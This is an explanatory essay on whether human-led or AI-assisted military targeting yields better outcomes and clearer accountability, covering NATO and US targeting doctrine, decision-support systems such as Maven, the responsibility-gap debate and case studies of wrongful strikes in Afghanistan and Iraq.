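# Human-Led and AI-Assisted Targeting: Which Gives Better Outcomes and Clearer Accountability?

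## How are targets chosen, and which steps can software take over?

Targeting is the process by which an armed force chooses what to attack, ranks the targets by priority, and matches each one with a weapon or some other means of acting on it. In a modern force, this is mostly desk work. Analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders in several headquarters build a file on a building, a vehicle or a person until someone with the authority approves a strike. Armed forces have used computers in this work for decades. More recently, they have begun using machine learning software, which finds patterns in large amounts of data, to help find and choose targets.

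Many people want humans to keep making targeting decisions because a person, unlike a machine, can be held accountable for a wrongful death. Others reply that armed forces killed many civilians before targeting software existed, and that few of those responsible were ever held accountable. Judging between these positions requires knowing which steps people and software each perform, from first suspecting a target to striking it.

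Two official manuals give a good public account: NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Both divide the work into a cycle of six phases, some of which can run at the same time. (Manuals describe how the work should go, which is not always how it goes.)

### One target, from suspicion to assessment

In a hypothetical case, a coalition is fighting an army that fires rockets at a river crossing from somewhere near a market town. Trucks have begun arriving at night at a disused cold store on the edge of the town.

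The cycle starts before anyone looks at the cold store. In NATO, member governments approve broad classes of target through the North Atlantic Council. The joint force commander then sets objectives, in this case stopping the rocket fire, and decides who may approve what.

The next step is target development. An intelligence analyst nominates the cold store and opens a file on it. The file must establish what the place is, where it is, what it does, what it looks like and why it matters to the enemy. Other intelligence staff check the file for accuracy. A US commander may also send it to outside intelligence agencies for vetting, which is meant for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or a possible civilian use. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander. Its purpose is to clarify the uncertainty, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", according to the Joint Chiefs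 of Staff.

A validation board then decides whether the cold store goes on a target list. The force commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board checks whether attacking the building would still serve the objective, whether the law and the rules of engagement allow it, and whether the sources are credible. The building can also go on a restricted list, which allows attack only under stated conditions, or on the no-strike list if, for example, the trucks turn out to be delivering vaccines.

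Planners then propose a weapon for hitting the target, and certified analysts estimate the civilian harm it would cause, given the houses nearby and the time of day. NATO has no method of its own for this estimate and uses the American one. NATO also tells commanders that the estimate aids their judgment but does not replace it.

The legal adviser should be involved from the beginning, reviewing the target and asking for more intelligence when the file doesn't contain enough. The commander, not the adviser, is responsible for targeting and approves the final prioritised list, which then counts as a formal order to the subordinate air, land or naval commands.

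An air headquarters includes the cold store in its orders and a crew flies the mission. The crew must rely on the facts it has and on those it should reasonably have obtained, and someone should call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the building is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Afterwards, intelligence staff assess the damage, operations staff assess how the bomb performed, and the harm analysts document what happened to civilians. The commander receives their findings, along with advice on whether to strike again.

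All of these steps take time. If a drone crew sees men loading crates at the cold store now, the staff switch to "dynamic" targeting, which is normally used for targets that come up in the current 24 hours. The same legal questions apply, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the file on such a target may be less detailed.

Even the slow version passes through about a dozen kinds of job, before any machine learning enters the picture.

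### The three legal duties

Legal arguments about machines in targeting keep coming back to three duties in the law of armed conflict.

*Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Attackers must therefore ask whether the cold store really holds weapons.

*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A commander might have to weigh harm to a family against the advantage of destroying rockets stored next door, and there is no common unit for comparing the two.

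*Precautions* require attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend the attack if the facts change. Using a smaller bomb, attacking at a different hour or watching for another day might each count.

Allies interpret these duties differently. Suppose the evidence on the cold store is evenly balanced. In cases of doubt, NATO presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a formal reservation against that sentence, arguing that customary law contains no such presumption for persons or objects and that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. Germany objected to a different passage, which leaves open whether a building with both civilian and military uses is a military objective. Germany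 holds that the military use makes it one by definition. Two allied officers could therefore look at the same file, with the same confidence percentage, and reach different legal conclusions, and better software would not settle which of them is right.

### Where software comes in

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts the output of this software into description, prediction and recommendation. One program may produce any or all of these.

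At the cold store, software could compare satellite images from night to night and flag the trucks. It could match phones detected at the site with call records and names. It could rank the cold store above eleven other suspect buildings, or summarise a week of intercepted messages that an analyst has no time to read. It could also check the coordinates against the no-strike list, or map the water and power lines that a bomb might cut. These checks get less attention than the other uses, though some commentators see them as a way to protect civilians.

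Blanchard and Bruun think software does little yet to help set a campaign's objectives. They place its current and near-future uses in the later phases of nominating and prioritising targets, tracking them, choosing weapons and assessing damage. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, draw on reports about Israeli systems such as Gospel and Lavender to argue that software already helps identify, select and nominate targets, and that this can displace people from decisions with legal weight.

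Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive story made with the AI Now Institute, shows how that might happen. In the story, software scanning satellite images flags twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre visited by unmarked trucks. A phone enters the area and sends a text. A program intercepts the text and translates part of it as "launching soon". The human translator is away. The system matches the phone to a 30-year-old man and scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, which is the threshold for classing him as a member. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it, and confirms the score.

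Both organisations are critics of military AI and wrote the story to make errors visible, so it is not evidence of how often real staffs behave like this. It is useful for showing where the person fits in the process. The analyst makes the decision, but a program has already processed nearly everything she could base it on, and she cannot read the dialect of the original text.

Legal review is the step that software is least able to take over. At an expert session summarized in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross said that an algorithm's output is only ever a technical proxy for a legal judgment. Detecting the shape of a tank, for example, does not establish whether attacking it at that moment, with the people then around it, would be lawful.

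The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to detect objects in drone video using software. The present system puts images, sensor readings and reports from many sources on one map and marks objects that its vision software has detected. Staff can then nominate a detected object as a target and choose a weapon in the same program. A person still approves the strike. NATO bought a version in 2025, and US forces used Maven in the war with Iran.

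### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision support system. Such software sorts data, flags or ranks possible targets, or estimates harm, and leaves the decision to strike to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. An example would be a drone sent to circle a town and dive on any vehicle that matches the profile of a rocket launcher.

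If an autonomous drone mistakes a grain lorry for a launcher, it attacks the lorry unless something stops it. If a decision support system makes the same mistake, the lorry is attacked only if a person believes the system and acts on it. Whoever launches the drone has to judge beforehand whether its attacks will be lawful, and that judgment may become outdated while the drone circles. A person who approves a strike on a lorry flagged by a decision support system judges that particular strike, but with the system's assessment already on the screen.

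The same machine can be a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages on its own. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from such cases that a system's category depends as much on its configuration, rules and command as on its hardware. They also warn that decision support can effectively become an autonomous weapon if operators approve whatever the system recommends.

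How likely that is may depend on what the software gives people. Gregor Pavlin, an engineer at the defence company Thales who spoke at the session Woodcock reported, distinguished programs that show what is there from programs that suggest what to do. When a program detects an object in a satellite image, the result goes to human decision-makers, who can catch an error. They have much less opportunity to do so when the program suggests an action. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps.

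### How human is "human-led"?

Targeting is human-led in the strict sense when people find, select and assess the targets, and software stores and displays information without nominating or ranking anything. Few advanced forces have worked entirely this way in recent decades. Nadibaidze and colleagues point out that armed forces used computerised aids long before current AI, for instance to detect objects in the sky or calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. In the US system of 2018, the "file" on the cold store would already have been a set of linked web pages in a central database. The program that helps estimate civilian harm is also decision support, although it may contain no machine learning.

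So "fully human-led" is a matter of degree, and the degrees run roughly like this:

| Degree | What software does with the cold store | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual analysis | Nothing | Work from photographs, paper maps and written reports |
| Storage and display | Holds the target file and shows the site on a map | Find, select and assess the target |
| Fixed calculation | Computes weapon effects and expected harm by set rules | Choose the inputs and weigh the result |
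| Detection and fusion | Flags the trucks and links phones to the site | Decide what the flags mean and whether to nominate |
| Automated nomination | Puts the site on a ranked list of proposed targets | Approve or reject |

Only the top two rows are strictly human-led. An autonomous weapon would go below the bottom row, because nobody approves the specific attack.

The scale describes individual steps in the process rather than whole armies, so a staff could take its nominations from a machine and still send an officer to look at the building. The row alone does not determine how much judgment anyone exercises. Klaudia Klonowska of the Asser Institute said at the same session that it matters a great deal whether a user has one hour or five. Someone working from an automated list with five hours and the original intercepts may well think harder about the cold store than someone with three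 minutes and a single flag.

The only major division in the table is between fixed calculation and what comes after it. A rule-based program gives the same output for the same input, so an investigator can rerun the calculation and find the incorrect number. With machine learning, it is often hard to reconstruct why the system flagged one building and not the one next to it.

### Two ways to judge the result

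Whether software improves targeting can be a question about outcomes or about accountability. Outcomes are how often a force hits the wrong target, how many civilians die, and whether the strikes achieve their military purpose. Accountability means that someone has to explain the decision and face consequences for it. It can involve punishment, compensation for the victims, and correction of whatever went wrong.

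A process can produce good outcomes but poor accountability. For example, the staff might bomb the cold store because a program ranked it first, without anyone looking into why. If the store was full of rockets, the street was empty, and the firing on the crossing stops, the outcome is good. But no one can explain the choice, and no one could have explained it if the store had been full of vaccines.

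Now imagine a slow process run entirely by people. The file lists its sources, the lawyer's advice is on record, and the commander thinks it over for a day. But the main informant is lying, and the strike kills nine people sheltering in the cold store. The commander explains the decision in public, the government pays the families, and the intelligence staff drop the informant and tighten their rules on single sources. This is about as much accountability as anyone could ask for, but it didn't prevent the deaths. The strike may not even have been a crime, because a commander's legal responsibility depends on the information reasonably available at the time.

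Over a long war, outcomes and accountability are more closely linked, because a force that never has to explain its mistakes has less reason to find out what caused them. Accountability depends heavily on records. NATO requires formal records of decision-making and any advice given, especially during target development and at the commander's decision. Blanchard and Bruun expect software to make decisions harder to trace, particularly when a machine's output enters early in the cycle and staff build on it later. But software could also make decisions easier to trace, since a program that logs every query and click would preserve more than the minutes of a meeting do.

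Even a good record does not settle who should be held to account. NATO places individual responsibility for obeying the law "at all levels, including governmental level". For the cold store, the analyst, the board, the commander, the crew and the ministers who approved the class of target could all be responsible.

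## Who can be held responsible for a wrongful strike, with and without AI?

Suppose the coalition bombs the cold store and kills fourteen people. There were no rockets, and the trucks had been bringing blankets and water to families who had fled the fighting and were sleeping inside. If people did all the targeting work, an investigator can ask the analyst why she thought the building was a weapons store.

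### The case for a human decision-maker

Much of the case for human-led targeting rests on that interview. The analyst can explain which photograph convinced her and what she made of the trucks, and the investigator can judge whether a careful person would have thought the same. She also knew beforehand that she might face an interview and a court martial, which gave her a reason to check the photographs again. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, argued in 2013 that without the promise of accountability, deterrence is weaker and civilians are less protected (cited in Scharf and Bazzy, 2026, *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*). If the analyst was at fault, a court can punish her, which may matter to the families even if it prevents nothing. She could also have refused to continue at any point before the strike. A soldier may refuse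 a plainly unlawful order, and in many armies must, whereas a program that ranks targets will normally do so for any logged-in user.

Some writers think the interview has value even if it deters no one. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, an essay on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), treats people's ability to demand that other people answer for killings as an ethical baseline.

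Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) claims that traditional warfare has a clear chain of command, whereas an autonomous weapon divides the decision among the machine, its developers and its operators, so that no single one of them is definitively responsible. The cold store example fits that claim poorly, because a dozen or so kinds of job shape a target file like this one even when people do all the work. The chain of command shows clearly who gave the order, but much less clearly who got the facts wrong. How often armies have punished anyone in such cases is a separate question.

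The value of a soldier's refusal to kill is also open to dispute. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, defends autonomous weapons. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), he argues that sparing people whom the law allows a soldier to kill has unintended consequences and is more likely to make war less humane than more humane. He adds that a soldier's compassion comes with biases and bad moods. Because his argument concerns mercy toward people who may lawfully be killed, it doesn't apply to a soldier who refuses to commit a crime.

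### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow's article "Killer Robots" (2007) makes the best-known argument that when autonomous machines kill, no one can fairly be held responsible. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signaled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he asks who that could be when the aircraft is autonomous.

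He considers whether the programmer could be held responsible. If she was careless, she is to blame. But if she warned the buyers that the system might sometimes attack the wrong people, they accepted that risk. And if the system learns from experience, she can neither predict nor control what it will do years later, so blaming her would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

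The commander seems easier to hold responsible, since he sent the aircraft and knew it might go wrong. Armies already hold officers responsible for where their shells land, even though shells can miss. Sparrow thinks this comparison gets weaker as the weapon chooses more of its own targets. If the commander's orders didn't determine whom the aircraft attacked, he is being blamed for something outside his control.

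The only remaining candidate is the machine, which made the choice. But punishing someone means doing something to them that they can mind, and Sparrow cannot see how anyone could do that to a machine. He concludes that nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths, so using the weapon is wrong. He compares the machine to a child soldier, who is independent enough that the officer doesn't control each shot but too young to be blamed.

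The argument that nobody can be held responsible is weakest when applied to the commander. An officer who releases an unpredictable weapon near people is arguably to blame for releasing it, whatever it then does. That seems right if he had no good reason to trust the weapon, but it is less convincing if the weapon had passed every test and then did something nobody foresaw.

Campaigners took the argument into diplomacy. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes the obstacles to holding anyone personally liable, in criminal or civil court, for the actions of a fully autonomous weapon. It warns that even a successful case might not deliver the kind of accountability people want. The standard scenario is still close to Sparrow's. As IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* describes it, an officer authorises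 the weapon, which then does something that would almost certainly be a crime if a human had done it.

### Does the gap exist when a person approves the strike?

Sparrow argues that the commander isn't to blame for the autonomous aircraft's strike because he didn't choose its victims. That argument seems to fail with decision support. A program may have put the cold store at the top of a list, but the commander chose to hit it when he approved the strike. Blanchard and Bruun report that humans remain responsible for legal judgments with both kinds of system and can't transfer that responsibility to a machine.

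People can be blameless because they lacked control or because they lacked knowledge. Decision support restores the commander's control but does little for his knowledge. He may be approving a file in which most of the facts come from a program whose workings nobody there can explain. Blanchard and Bruun expect two problems from the debate on autonomous weapons to reappear here. One is the "black box", meaning that nobody can say why the system produced a given output. The other is "many hands", meaning that the output reflects choices by many people over many years.

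Human control can also weaken. Rethinking SLIC quotes Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack on highly autonomous weapons displacing soldiers from the roles to which liability normally attaches. An analyst who approves whatever appears on the screen is in much the same position, even though she still gives the approval. A court would have to decide whether the commander should have believed the decision-support system, whereas with an autonomous weapon it would have to decide whether he should have launched it.

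### What the law requires

Killing civilians is a war crime only if the accused person had a certain state of mind, which a prosecutor must prove. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge. Knowledge here means being aware of the relevant facts, or being aware that a result will follow if things take their normal course.

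An honest mistake of fact can defeat a charge of intentionally attacking civilians, because someone who believes that a building holds rockets does not intend to do that. Scharf and Bazzy apply this to software, arguing that the operator meant to strike the target on the screen, so the issue becomes whether relying on faulty intelligence was a reasonable mistake. But where a crime requires intent, even an unreasonable mistake can be a defence if it was genuine. In practice, the less reasonable the mistake, the harder it is to convince a court that it was genuine.

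Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness, which means seeing a serious risk and going ahead anyway, is enough for a war crimes conviction. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, holds that the "willful" conduct required for war crimes covers both intent and recklessness, and that without either, nobody can or should be criminally liable. Scharf and Bazzy note that recklessness is typically not enough for many international crimes. One court might therefore convict a reckless officer whom another would acquit. Negligence, which means failing to notice a risk that a careful person would have noticed, is usually not enough for a war crimes conviction in any court, though national military law may punish it as neglect of duty.

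Command responsibility is the main exception. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces its modern form to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. Commanders are liable if they had effective control over subordinates, knew or should have known of their crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is much easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, so it does not make a commander liable for an analyst's honest mistake.

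A state can be responsible for a wrongful strike even if no soldier is convicted. Under the general law of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, the acts of a state's armed forces are acts of the state, so it owes reparation if a strike breaches its obligations. Lawyers dispute whether an honest and reasonable mistake counts as a breach. Even when the breach is clear, victims may struggle to find a court that will hear their case.

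### One strike, two mistakes

In the human version of the cold store strike, the analyst studies night photographs, sees men carrying long crates, and concludes that the crates hold rockets, when they actually hold folding beds. In the software version, a program flags the building as a weapons store because of its size, heat and traffic pattern, the same features as in Scharf and Bazzy's example of a misidentified shelter. The analyst sees nothing to contradict the flag and passes it on. In both versions, the commander approves the strike, honestly believing that it will destroy rockets.

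| Who | Analyst misreads the crates | Program misclassifies the building |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | No war crime, because she honestly believed it was a weapons store | The same, if she honestly believed the flag |
| Commander | No war crime of his own, and no subordinate's crime to answer for | The same |
| Developer | Not involved | No intent to harm civilians, and a long way from the strike |
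| State | Owes reparation if the strike breached its obligations | The same |

The criminal result is identical. To find a difference, somebody has to be careless.

The case changes if one of the photographs also shows children's clothes on a washing line. In the human version, the analyst notices them and suspects that families have moved in, but leaves this out of the file because the board meets in an hour. A court that accepts recklessness as enough for guilt could convict her, because she saw a serious risk and went ahead. The commander might also be liable if he should have known that she left evidence out of her files and he did nothing about it.

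In the software version, the clothes are in the image data, but the program gives them no weight. The analyst sees only the flag, and the developer has never heard of the town. The same fourteen people die, but nobody saw the clue and ignored it, so no person committed the oversight that might have been a crime in the human version.

A prosecutor could still look for recklessness in the policy behind the strikes. Suppose everyone knows that one flag in ten is wrong. If the staff approve a hundred flags, they should expect about ten mistakes, and if the errors are independent, the chance of making none is about one in 38,000. Wrongful strikes are therefore almost certain over the whole campaign, even though each strike is 90% likely to be on a real target. It is hard to say whether the officer who set that policy knows that civilians will die "in the ordinary course of events", but the question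 concerns whoever accepted the error rate more than the analyst.

Software might even help the prosecutor. If its error rate has been measured, that figure could help prove what a commander knew, and armies seldom have such a figure for human analysts. But the evidence about a particular strike may be worse. Scharf and Bazzy warn that if a system has changed since the strike, investigators may be unable to reconstruct how it worked at the time. An analyst can forget or lie, but courts have long experience with witnesses who do.

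### Heller's objection

Heller thinks the responsibility gap is a much weaker objection to autonomous weapons than critics suppose. In his 2023 article on the concept of "the human" in the critique of autonomous weapons, he argues that real soldiers, with their biases, fear and fatigue, are nothing like the clear-headed figure whom critics compare with machines. On accountability, in a passage that Marta Bo of the Asser Institute quotes in her reply, he gives two examples. In one, a soldier fires on a vehicle that he genuinely believes is an enemy tank. In the other, a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians. No one is criminally responsible in either case, and armies go on using soldiers and missiles. Heller concludes that the gap autonomous weapons create is a concern only if it is larger than the existing one. He expects machines to become better than people at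 recognising targets, which could make the gap smaller.

The cold store strike supports his argument if the mistake was an honest one. If the law acquits the analyst who misread the crates, it is odd to treat an acquittal after a software error as a scandal unique to machines.

Whether AI widens the accountability gap depends largely on whether one counts unpunished mistakes or their share of all mistakes. In an invented example, human analysts make ten mistakes in a hundred strikes, two of them reckless, and courts punish only those two, leaving eight unpunished. Software cuts the mistakes to five, but nobody is culpable for any of them. The number of unpunished mistakes falls from eight to five, while their share rises from 80% to 100%. Someone who mainly wants fewer civilian deaths will prefer the software, but someone who cares about accountability for its own sake may not.

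### Bo's reply

Bo concedes that the accountability gap in human-led targeting is real, and thinks it extends beyond the cases Heller mentions, but she denies that it is inevitable. She attributes it partly to the law, which mainly criminalises intended harm, but also to a lack of political will and a habit of treating civilian deaths as unavoidable. She sees the existing gap as a failure to fix rather than a baseline for judging machines.

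She also objects to Heller's comparison of human errors with machine errors, because most armed forces plan to combine people and machines, and their errors are then hard to separate. In the software version of the cold store strike, people chose and labelled the images used to train the program. Others set the confidence level at which it would raise a flag. The flag then influenced what the analyst thought she was looking at. If she had three minutes to check it and missed the clothes, that looks like human error, but the people who designed the procedure made it very likely. Bo borrows the term "forced error" for a human mistake that earlier features of the system made inevitable.

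This also means that the wrong person can be blamed. Bo cites aviation research which found that, as automated systems took over more of the flying, the pilot, as the nearest human, was still held responsible for failures in a system he or she only partly controlled. At the cold store, the nearest human is the analyst, who had less influence over the outcome than almost anyone else involved.

Bo expects criminal law to shift its focus from people who launch unlawful attacks to people who fail to supervise, and from what they intended to the risks they could foresee. In the worked case, that would mean asking the commander why nobody checked the flag against the photographs, and asking the developer whether anyone had tested the program on buildings full of displaced people. Her account is partly a forecast, because when she wrote, no court had tried a war crime committed with an AI targeting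 system.

In his 2025 rejoinder, Heller accepts that human-machine collaboration needs to be studied in its own right. He treats the effect of decision support as an empirical question, and asks why anyone would say the software "hampers" human judgment if it makes targeting more accurate. Where its advice is good, he suggests, the problem may be the person who ignores it. He does not return to accountability, which leaves Bo's point about it unanswered in their exchange.

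Heller seems right that honest mistakes escape criminal liability with or without a machine. The example of the children's clothes better supports Bo. If software turns reckless oversights into innocent ones, a count of mistakes won't reveal the change. Neither of them has evidence on how often that happens.

### Could existing law be stretched?

Michael Scharf, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, and Isabelle Bazzy, a law student there, want to close the gap without a new treaty. They fear that reopening the law of war now would weaken it. They also reject strict liability, which would allow convictions without proof of fault. It would provide a defendant for the strike on the cold store, but that person might be an analyst or commander who had done everything properly.

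Scharf and Bazzy's first proposal is to treat the software as a "digital subordinate" under command responsibility, which requires a commander to train subordinates, step in to prevent crimes, and discipline offenders. For software, training becomes design, testing and updating, and stepping in means monitoring the system and being able to stop it. Discipline falls on the people behind the software, since punishing the program would be pointless. Scharf and Bazzy would also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a kind, each with authority over part of the system.

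In the cold store case, this would make the commander's guilt depend on what he should have known rather than what he believed. It would matter whether anyone had tested the program on shelters and whether he knew how often it was wrong. If he never asked, he could be guilty even though he sincerely thought he was bombing rockets.

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, and Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that AI lacks agency and intent. A court would therefore have to treat the program's error as if it were a crime. A commander could then go to prison for negligently trusting a faulty program, but not for negligently trusting an analyst who made an honest mistake, because the analyst committed no crime. A developer is also hard to regard as a commander, since someone who wrote the code years earlier cannot halt a strike.

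The other proposal is to treat the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who knowingly contributed to its use as accessories. It is based on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel leader whom the ICC convicted as an accessory in 2014 over an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges found that he had knowingly made a significant contribution to the group that committed the crimes, including by helping to supply its weapons.

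This would extend liability to people who escape it in the table above. A procurement officer who bought the program after reading that it confused shelters with weapons stores might be an accessory, as might the officer who cut the review time to three minutes despite warnings. An analyst who had no reason to doubt the flag would probably still be innocent. Scharf and Bazzy argue that it would also remove an incentive to stay ignorant, though that depends on how much knowledge a court requires. They sometimes write "knew or should have known", a lower standard than the knowing contribution for which the judges convicted Katanga.

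The comparison with Katanga has another weakness. The fighters he helped meant to attack the people of Bogoro, whereas nobody meant to attack the families in the cold store, and the program had no purpose that anyone could share. Courts could extend the law to cover such a case, but that would be a bigger step than Scharf and Bazzy's phrase "flexibility in the application of existing principles" suggests.

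Neither proposal would change what the state owes the families. Crootof instead proposes "war torts," which would make states pay for serious violations by autonomous weapons even when no individual has committed a crime.

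## Were people held to account when human-led strikes killed civilians?

Even when the law does not punish an honest mistake, an army can discipline an officer, compensate a victim's family or change its rules. The record of past strikes gives some idea of how often armies take these steps.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger, argues for keeping people in charge of decisions to kill. In Afghanistan in 2009, he authorised his platoon to fire on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Supporters of human-led targeting have this kind of accountability in mind. But the wounded were American soldiers, so their own army had good reason to find out what had gone wrong. Afghan or Iraqi villagers who are bombed usually have to rely on the army that bombed them to investigate.

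### When the killing was deliberate

Soldiers sometimes go to prison for killing civilians, mostly when nobody can claim the killings were a mistake. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam, many at close range. The Army charged about two dozen officers and men with the killings or with covering them up. Courts martial convicted only Lieutenant William Calley, who received a life sentence for murdering 22 people. President Nixon had him moved to house arrest within days, his superiors later shortened the sentence, and he was free by the end of 1974. A court martial acquitted Calley's company commander, Captain Ernest Medina.

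A massacre on the ground with many witnesses led to one conviction, and prosecutions for bombing have been even rarer. According to an article in Lawfare, many Axis leaders were hanged after the Second World War for devastating cities with ground forces, but none was prosecuted for indiscriminate bombing.

The four strikes below differ from My Lai because the people who ordered them said they believed they were attacking an enemy. People chose all four targets, although a computer model also estimated the harm at Hawija.

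### The fuel tankers near Kunduz, 2009

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) gives the fullest public account of the first strike. On 3 September 2009, Taliban fighters hijacked two fuel tankers in northern Afghanistan. The tankers got stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from a German base, and the fighters enlisted people from nearby villages to siphon off fuel. Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the base, watched the crowd on aerial video while an informant told his staff by phone that no civilians were there.

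When the surveillance aircraft ran low on fuel, headquarters said it would send more air support only if troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein declared that they were, although they weren't. Two American jets arrived, and the pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people. Klein refused and ordered two 500-pound bombs. Among the dead were Abdul Hanan's two sons, aged twelve and eight. Nobody established how many people died, and estimates range from 14 to 142.

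Several German bodies then examined the order, and they did not agree:

- The federal prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010. Klein had believed that only insurgents were present, so he lacked the required intent. The prosecutor added that even several dozen foreseeable civilian deaths would not have been disproportionate.
- The armed forces looked into whether Klein had broken NATO's rules for the mission and found no breach of discipline, as Connor (2010), in *Kunduz colonel cleared*, reported that August.
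- A parliamentary commission concluded in 2011 that he had partly violated the rules of engagement and that the strike should not have been ordered. It also called his decision comprehensible, since he had acted to protect his soldiers.
- The civil courts rejected Hanan's claim for damages. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice held that individuals could not claim directly under international law and that Klein had not culpably broken its rules.

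Hanan took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights, complaining only about the quality of the criminal investigation. The judges unanimously found no violation. The central question was what Klein had believed, and radio recordings and thermal images that nobody could have tampered with supported his account. The judges did think that Klein should not have taken part in early interviews and site visits, because his own conduct was under investigation. They also noted that the prosecutor had closed the case four days after Hanan filed a complaint, without hearing him. *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), by the human-rights group ECCHR, stresses the court's confirmation that Germany had been obliged to investigate.

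This is close to the interview that supporters of human-led targeting want. Prosecutors and members of parliament questioned a named officer, and the public learned why he had given the order. His answers also cleared him, and similar answers would clear most commanders who made an honest mistake.

### The bomb factory at Hawija, 2015

On the night of 2 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. American staff had planned the strike. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that they reworked the plan until their model predicted no civilian deaths, because the Dutch would carry out only strikes expected to kill no civilians. The plan did not account for the explosives in the factory blowing up. Displaced families were squatting in the surrounding buildings. The death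 toll is usually given as at least 70, but the Dutch peace organisation PAX estimates at least 85.

In 2019, the Dutch government acknowledged the civilian deaths from its airstrike in Hawija. An independent commission led by Winnie Sorgdrager then investigated for more than four years and found that the Netherlands had taken calculated risks and relied heavily on limited American intelligence, according to NL Times' *Dutch airstrike in Hawija took deliberate risks, resulting in civilian deaths*. It also found that the government had misinformed parliament. Jeanine Hennis, then defence minister, had told MPs that the pilot could have aborted the mission over doubts about the risks. The commission concluded that the pilot had no say in that decision, according to DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025).

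Two months after the commission published its report, the ministry found video, taken the morning after the strike, that showed severe damage to nearby homes. According to NL Times, the minister, Ruben Brekelmans, ordered an inquiry into why the detachment commander had not reported probable civilian deaths. In January 2026 Brekelmans travelled to Iraq and apologised. The ministry still maintains that the strike was lawful, and nobody has been prosecuted for it.

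The Hawija strike shows that a human decision does not always leave a clear trail. Staff from two countries had each contributed part of the decision. Establishing roughly who had known what took almost ten years and required a commission and a video that had been lost.

### Two American strikes

On 3 October 2015, an American gunship supporting Afghan troops fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the city of Kunduz, killing 42 staff and patients. The crew had been looking for a different building, and MSF had given US forces the hospital's coordinates beforehand. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, investigated and published a redacted report in April 2016. It found that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but that the attack was not a war crime because none of them had known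 they were attacking a hospital. Sixteen people, including a general, received administrative penalties such as reprimands or removal from command, but none faced criminal charges. Some lawyers objected that Central Command had the law wrong, since recklessness can be enough for some war crimes.

The other strike took place in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal. A drone crew followed a car for hours, believing it carried a bomb, then fired a missile at it in a family's courtyard. The missile killed ten civilians, including an aid worker for an American charity and, as Just Security notes, seven children. America's most senior military officer at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted the mistake less than three weeks later, after reporters traced the driver. An Air Force general reviewed the case and found errors but no violation of law, and in December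 2021 the defense secretary accepted advice to punish nobody.

The hospital attack led to sixteen penalties and the Kabul strike to none. The most likely explanation is that investigators found broken rules in the first case and not in the second. If so, people risk discipline mainly for departing from procedure, and they face little risk when a strike that follows procedure kills a family.

| Strike | People killed | Criminal case | Discipline | Money |
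| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kunduz tankers, 2009 | 14 to 142, disputed | Opened and dropped | Case closed, no breach found | $5,000 per victim |
| Hawija, 2015 | At least 70 | No prosecution | Inquiry into the commander's reporting | About €4 million for the region |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | 42 | No charges | 16 people penalised | Condolence payments and funds for rebuilding |
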